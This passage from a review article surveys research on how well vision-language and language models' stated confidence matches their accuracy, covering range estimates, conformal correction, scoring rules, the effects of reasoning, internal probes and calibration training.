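| Wording | Qwen3-VL-2B, mean confidence | InternVL3.5-2B, mean confidence |
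|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| How likely the answer is to be correct | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| With an instruction to give a low number if the image is unclear | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Changing the prompt's wording shifted stated confidence by up to 23 points, but no version brought it close to actual accuracy. Telling Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number raised its stated confidence.

Letting a model decline to answer may work better than asking it for a number. In the fog tests, models declined more often as accuracy fell when the option to decline named the reason, but some did so much less when the option was just "I don't know". *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) found that a simple instruction to abstain when uncertain made models much more reliable on natural images, but not on specialist tasks such as classifying galaxies.

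### Measurement or testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, questions whether calibration is the right test. It argues that token probabilities resemble measurements, so it makes sense to check them against accuracy, but that a stated confidence is testimony, like a witness's report. A trustworthy witness has reasons, is only as sure as those reasons justify, and becomes less sure when something undercuts them.

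The paper describes an illustrative test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images. The researchers added noise, covered parts of the images and challenged the model's answers in text. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the damage was mild, its confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited became weaker.

The paper goes too far in calling the use of calibration here a category error. People's stated probabilities are testimony too, and psychologists compared them with accuracy for decades. A witness who is "95% sure" every time and right half the time is unreliable, however good the reasons sound. High confidence under mild damage may also be justified. In Ferdous's study, five of the six kinds of damage left Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at 87% or higher, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have been less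 confident depends partly on whether it made more errors, which is a question about calibration.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) argues that an average calibration score cannot show whether a model's confidence depends on its reasoning, and provides some evidence that it often does not. The researchers varied parts of the reasoning written by Qwen3-VL-8B and measured how much this changed its confidence in what it had seen. The change was very small in about 64% to 73% of cases before VL-Calibration training and 70% to 79% after it. Training can therefore bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy without making that confidence depend more on its written reasoning.

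### Ranges for order-of-magnitude estimates

Counting objects in photographs tests vision and uncertainty together. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested numerical ranges using text alone. Its benchmark, FermiEval, contains 1,000 estimation puzzles from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is given as an exponent of ten, so the answer for the pennies is 13, meaning about 10^13.

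The researchers asked small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for whole numbers L and U such that the true value would lie between 10^L and 10^U with a given probability, which ranged from 90% to 99.8%.

Coverage is not enough to judge such ranges, because a model could reach 100% by always giving an enormous range. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler score, which penalizes both width and misses:

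Winkler score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the range

Here α is the share of misses allowed at the stated confidence level, such as 0.10 for a 90% range, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For the pennies, a range of 11 to 14 contains the answer and scores 3. A range of 10 to 12 is narrower but misses by 1, so at the 90% level it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. At the 99% level, the same range would score 202. Models get the best expected score by reporting ranges that match their actual uncertainty.

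On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so asking for a higher confidence level made practically no difference to coverage. The reference answers are also estimates, and some may be wrong, but about a third would have to be wrong to explain the shortfall at 99%.

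### Correcting the ranges

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much to widen the ranges. For each of these questions, the researcher records how far the true value lies outside the model's range, with a negative number if it lies inside. The researcher sorts these n distances from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Every new range then grows by that distance at both ends.

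Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for 19 questions with known answers. Twelve ranges contain the true value, and the other seven miss by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 powers of ten. If the twelve count as distances of 0, the 18th smallest distance (0.9 × 20 = 18) is 3, so the method widens each new range by three powers of ten at both ends. The range for the pennies grows from 10^10 to 10^12 into 10^7 to 10^15, which contains the answer but spans a factor of 100 million instead of 100.

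This method guarantees at least the requested coverage on average if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. It brought every model in the study close to its target. At the 99% level, it also reduced the Winkler score by 59% on average, because the penalty for misses had been so large. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone. The method widens all ranges by the same amount, so it does not show which questions are hard for the model.

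### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage barely changed with the stated level. They suppose that a model has a probability distribution over possible answers but uses only a random slice of it in any one reply, as if that slice were the whole distribution.

If the slice always holds a share β of the total probability, a range meant to have 90% coverage actually has 0.9 × β. With β at 65%, coverage would be 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

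The match is not strong evidence for the hypothesis, because a model whose ranges did not depend on the requested percentage would also have flat coverage. The hypothesis also makes the more specific prediction that, if the model answers the same question many times, its lower and upper bounds will vary in a way that reveals the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this follows from their assumptions, but the corrections they report testing are instead conformal prediction and a method based on token probabilities. The proof also concerns only the model's full distribution. If that distribution is wrong, as it may be for questions on which the model has little information, ranges recovered from it could still miss the true value too often.

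### Ranges from stronger models

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that larger models do adjust their ranges to the requested level. It tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about numbers that would appear in later news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search older news articles before giving a 90% range. The ranges contained the correct number 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate, at 61.5%.

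In a separate comparison of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the ranges widened as the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 95%, but not enough, so the gap between requested and actual coverage grew. All 11 models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, so the width of a range gave some indication of how reliable the answer was, even though the ranges were too narrow overall. Coverage was worse for large numbers, falling from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% when it was over 100,000.

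Results were much worse on population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They calculated the answers from survey and other data, choosing figures that published sources did not state directly. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

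Conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but it made the ranges much less precise. Hobor and colleagues describe the necessary expansion as two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected ranges are four to ten times as wide as the originals.

Besides giving ranges that are too narrow, models make some estimates that are far off. On one US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of algorithms. The predicted ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet GPT-5's contained the correct value only 15.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% for random ranges. Widening a badly placed range can make it contain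 the correct value, but the range may then be too wide to be useful.

A model that leads on other tasks does not necessarily lead on numerical estimates. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave models datasets and tools to analyze them, then asked about causes and effects. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a discrete answer, which included recognizing when the data could not settle the question, while the open model GLM 5.3 passed 72.8%. On numerical answers, however, GPT-6 Astra's error score was 0.507 and GLM 5.3's was 0.454, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra's score varied widely between runs, so the two may be about equally good at these. The score combines errors in single estimates with penalties for ranges that miss the true value, so it does not measure coverage separately.

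## Language models: task difficulty, reasoning and the sources of overconfidence

When researchers damaged photographs, the models' accuracy fell but their stated confidence barely changed. Models also adjust their confidence too little when text questions get harder. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on questions of varying difficulty and found that the models adjusted their confidence even less than people, who also adjust theirs too little.

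### A weak response to difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 11 models, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the questions. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, they were right 58.6% of the time and tended to be overconfident. On science questions and on reading passages from the SAT, a college admission test, they were consistently underconfident, except for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, as the average did in the 2024 experiments. In one of the six sets, the models rated answers supplied by the researchers instead of giving their own. About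 half of those answers were false, so overconfidence on that set means accepting someone else's false answer.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex, the age that the person has already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely the true age is to fall within the margin. US life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the probability that the prediction is right:

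Chance of success = Σ (chance of reaching age i) × (chance of dying at age i), for every age i within the margin

A prediction of a man's age at death is almost certain to be within 20 years of the truth if he has already reached 80, but a prediction based only on a person's sex will probably be off by more than a year.

With the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true chance of being correct was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46.3 points while the true chance rose by 82.4, a ratio of 0.56. On a straight line between these two results, confidence would match the true chance at about 66%, with overconfidence below that level and underconfidence above it.

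A weak response to difficulty is enough to produce the hard-easy effect, without a separate tendency to overrate hard answers. Difficulty directly affects accuracy, but confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less. In studies that sort questions by how often people got them right, chance can create part of the effect, because unlucky errors push questions into the "hard" group. LifeEval avoids this problem by taking difficulty from life tables. But its prompts state the margin, and most hard questions give no such clue, so models may respond even less to difficulty elsewhere.

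The 2024 math results fit the idea that confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, since all four models stated near-total confidence whatever their accuracy. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4 was much less confident on sentiment than on math, when it was about as accurate on both. Difficulty explains the slope of the line above, but its height seems to depend on the kind of question.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) suggests why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could state the same confidence on math despite very different accuracy. It found that a model's estimate of difficulty predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. A model's stated confidence may therefore reflect how hard a question looks in general and contain little information about that model's own ability to answer it.

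### Are more accurate models better calibrated?

The 2024 results suggested that GPT-4 was more accurate than its rivals but not better calibrated. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the same issue in 15 newer models, using 200 private four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known texts, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

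They evaluated the models with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, several despite reasonable accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, even though it was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models.

The evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge is weaker among the top models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.7%), was not the best calibrated. They say Claude Opus 4.6 was, but they report a Brier score of 0.103 for both models.

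The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, almost as good as the two leading models. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones well. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 0.143, and its actual score improved on that by less than the volunteer's improved on 0.208. However, this is only one person, and some of the volunteer's improvement could have come from just recognizing the unknowable questions.

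Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that newer and larger models were generally no better at discrimination, though Claude models were an exception. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study on guessing an author's age, the stated confidence of five of six leading models was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so on this unusual task a high confidence figure mainly reflected which model gave it.

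### Reasoning before answering

The 2024 math prompt banned intermediate steps, so it did not test whether reasoning would improve confidence as well as accuracy. Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models with six chat models on LifeEval. In the last column below, 0 means that confidence fully adjusted to difficulty, and 1 means that it did not adjust at all.

| Model | Mean chance of success | Mean confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
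|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

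The best possible predictions would succeed 56.8% of the time, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B came within four points of that. Because the models were about equally good at the task, the differences in ECE come almost entirely from their stated confidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated roughly 80% confidence whether the margin was one year or 20.

The chat models were also prompted to reason step by step, so reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. Training for reasoning might explain it, but several reasoning models were also newer or larger. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the closest match because they share a base model. R1's ECE was a quarter of V3's.

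ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within one model by running GPT-5 at three settings. Its Brier score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Some extra reasoning helped and more did not, although any gain in accuracy would also have improved the score. On tasks with many steps, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. There, reasoning models did no better than the others, or did worse.

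In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that solving a problem and stating confidence in the same response makes calibration worse, which looks like the opposite of LifeEval's conclusion. Their evidence comes from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each prompt, they found the direction in which activations differ between high and low stated confidence, and the direction in which they differ between high and low accuracy. They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

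The similarity reached +0.26 when the prompt asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. Miao and Ungar call this effect "reasoning contamination".

The name is misleading, because in their combined prompt they ask for the rating before the solution. They also recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The model's reasoning therefore could not have affected the result, though the instruction to solve the problem could have. On LifeEval, the models reasoned first and could use that reasoning when they stated their confidence. The first study also measured internal directions, while the LifeEval study measured errors in stated confidence, so the two do not conflict.

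Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for separating the tasks. They asked the model for only its confidence in one prompt, then for the answer in another. This significantly reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and GPQA, and made confidence more sensitive to difficulty. Two years earlier, asking ChatGPT for its confidence after it had answered worsened its calibration, so the effect of asking separately may depend on whether the model has already answered.

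### Possible causes

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that models imitate people. Xiong and colleagues suspected this in 2023 because models tended to give round, high figures. Rounding is still common. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. But rounding does not by itself raise average confidence. Xu and colleagues have better evidence that confidence can follow human patterns instead of accuracy. When they told models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes while accuracy stayed the same.

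Preference training may raise confidence further. In RLHF, a reward model scores replies as people would. If it gives confident replies higher scores, stated confidence will rise even when the answers are no better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why GPT-4's token probabilities became less calibrated during such training.

Miao and Ungar's figures support part of this account. Before chat training, Llama 3.1 8B stated 45% to 52% confidence on average across four question sets, and Qwen2.5-7B stated 60% to 67%. The chat versions of both models stated about 88%. But Mistral 7B's chat version stated 63%, within the original model's range of 54% to 65%. Chat training also includes more than preference training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training. The original models were already poorly calibrated on math, with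 ECEs of 15 to 36 points.

Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward contains no information about how confident the model should be. A wrong answer gets no reward whether the model states 20% or 99% confidence, so the training does not discourage false certainty.

### Confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain good information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would get a question right over repeated attempts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

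The two probes used nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly unrelated, so this comparison could have missed a more complicated connection. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions for each signal, which were about as far apart as random groups.

They then added a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations, which moved stated confidence up or down. On math, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence ranged from 23% to 99% with the amount added. Using the accuracy probe to choose the amount for each question reduced ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures use averages over 50 stated confidences and 50 solutions per question, which takes more compute than asking once.

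In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two models, each with about three billion parameters, answer questions and then rate their confidence in their answers. For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation, substituted the correct answer, and traced which parts of the model accounted for the change in confidence.

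The main components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three question sets. Removing the most important connections, fewer than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the internal preference for high figures over low ones. Adjusting ten components in Qwen2.5-3B reduced ECE on a set of trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111.

In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the components' activations with a fixed average cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the version with the lower ECE was probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

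The selection of examples also affects what we can conclude about these components. Zhao and colleagues searched for them using examples where the model's confidence fell sharply when its wrong answer was replaced with the correct one. The components may therefore partly reflect how plausible the model rates an answer. If the model rates a false answer well above the correct one, reporting that rating more faithfully will not reveal the error.

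### What training repairs

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found evidence of this limit. They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 on held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a probe rather than the model's text, so it does not show that the models learned to state their confidence better.

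Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. One candidate was accuracy, which they defined as the probability that the model gives the correct option. The other was consistency, or how strongly the model favors one option, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

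On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on medicine or general science, the models' confidence tracked consistency again.

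Training therefore taught the models how often they were right on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, it mostly taught them to detect how settled their answer was, which helps when they are unsure of a wrong answer but not when they give it consistently. Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe and measured the calibration gains on the same math dataset, so those gains may not carry over to unfamiliar topics either.

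Another approach trains the model to write a better figure by subtracting each answer's Brier score from its reward:

Reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A confident wrong answer now receives a lower reward than a hesitant wrong one. For a given answer, the average reward is highest when the model states the true chance that the answer is right.

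Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this reward improved Qwen3-8B's ECE but not its discrimination. The model learns only from the confidences it states, and before this training fewer than 5% of them were below 50%, so it was rarely rewarded for a low one. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination by first training the model on examples with a balanced range of confidences.

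*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) had the same shortage of low figures at first. Cacioli first trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions that it usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an analysis not planned in advance, including the other questions raised AUROC to 0.774, but the model then stated almost only 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% at 95%, so both figures were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points.

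### Models that underrate themselves

Some recent results point toward underconfidence. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 in which recent models also underestimated their general capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of overall capability. Giving models web access and tools to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Variengien suspects that the estimates depend more on descriptions of older models in the training text than on the models' own performance. An earlier version of the study of multi-step tasks, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it could complete.

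A model's estimate of its general capability is different from its confidence in a single answer. A model might predict that it will get 50 of 100 questions right, get 70 right, and still state 95% confidence in each of its 30 wrong answers. Michael and colleagues describe the human equivalent, a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed, and so is too certain of an estimate that is too low. Variengien's finding is therefore compatible with overconfidence in individual answers.
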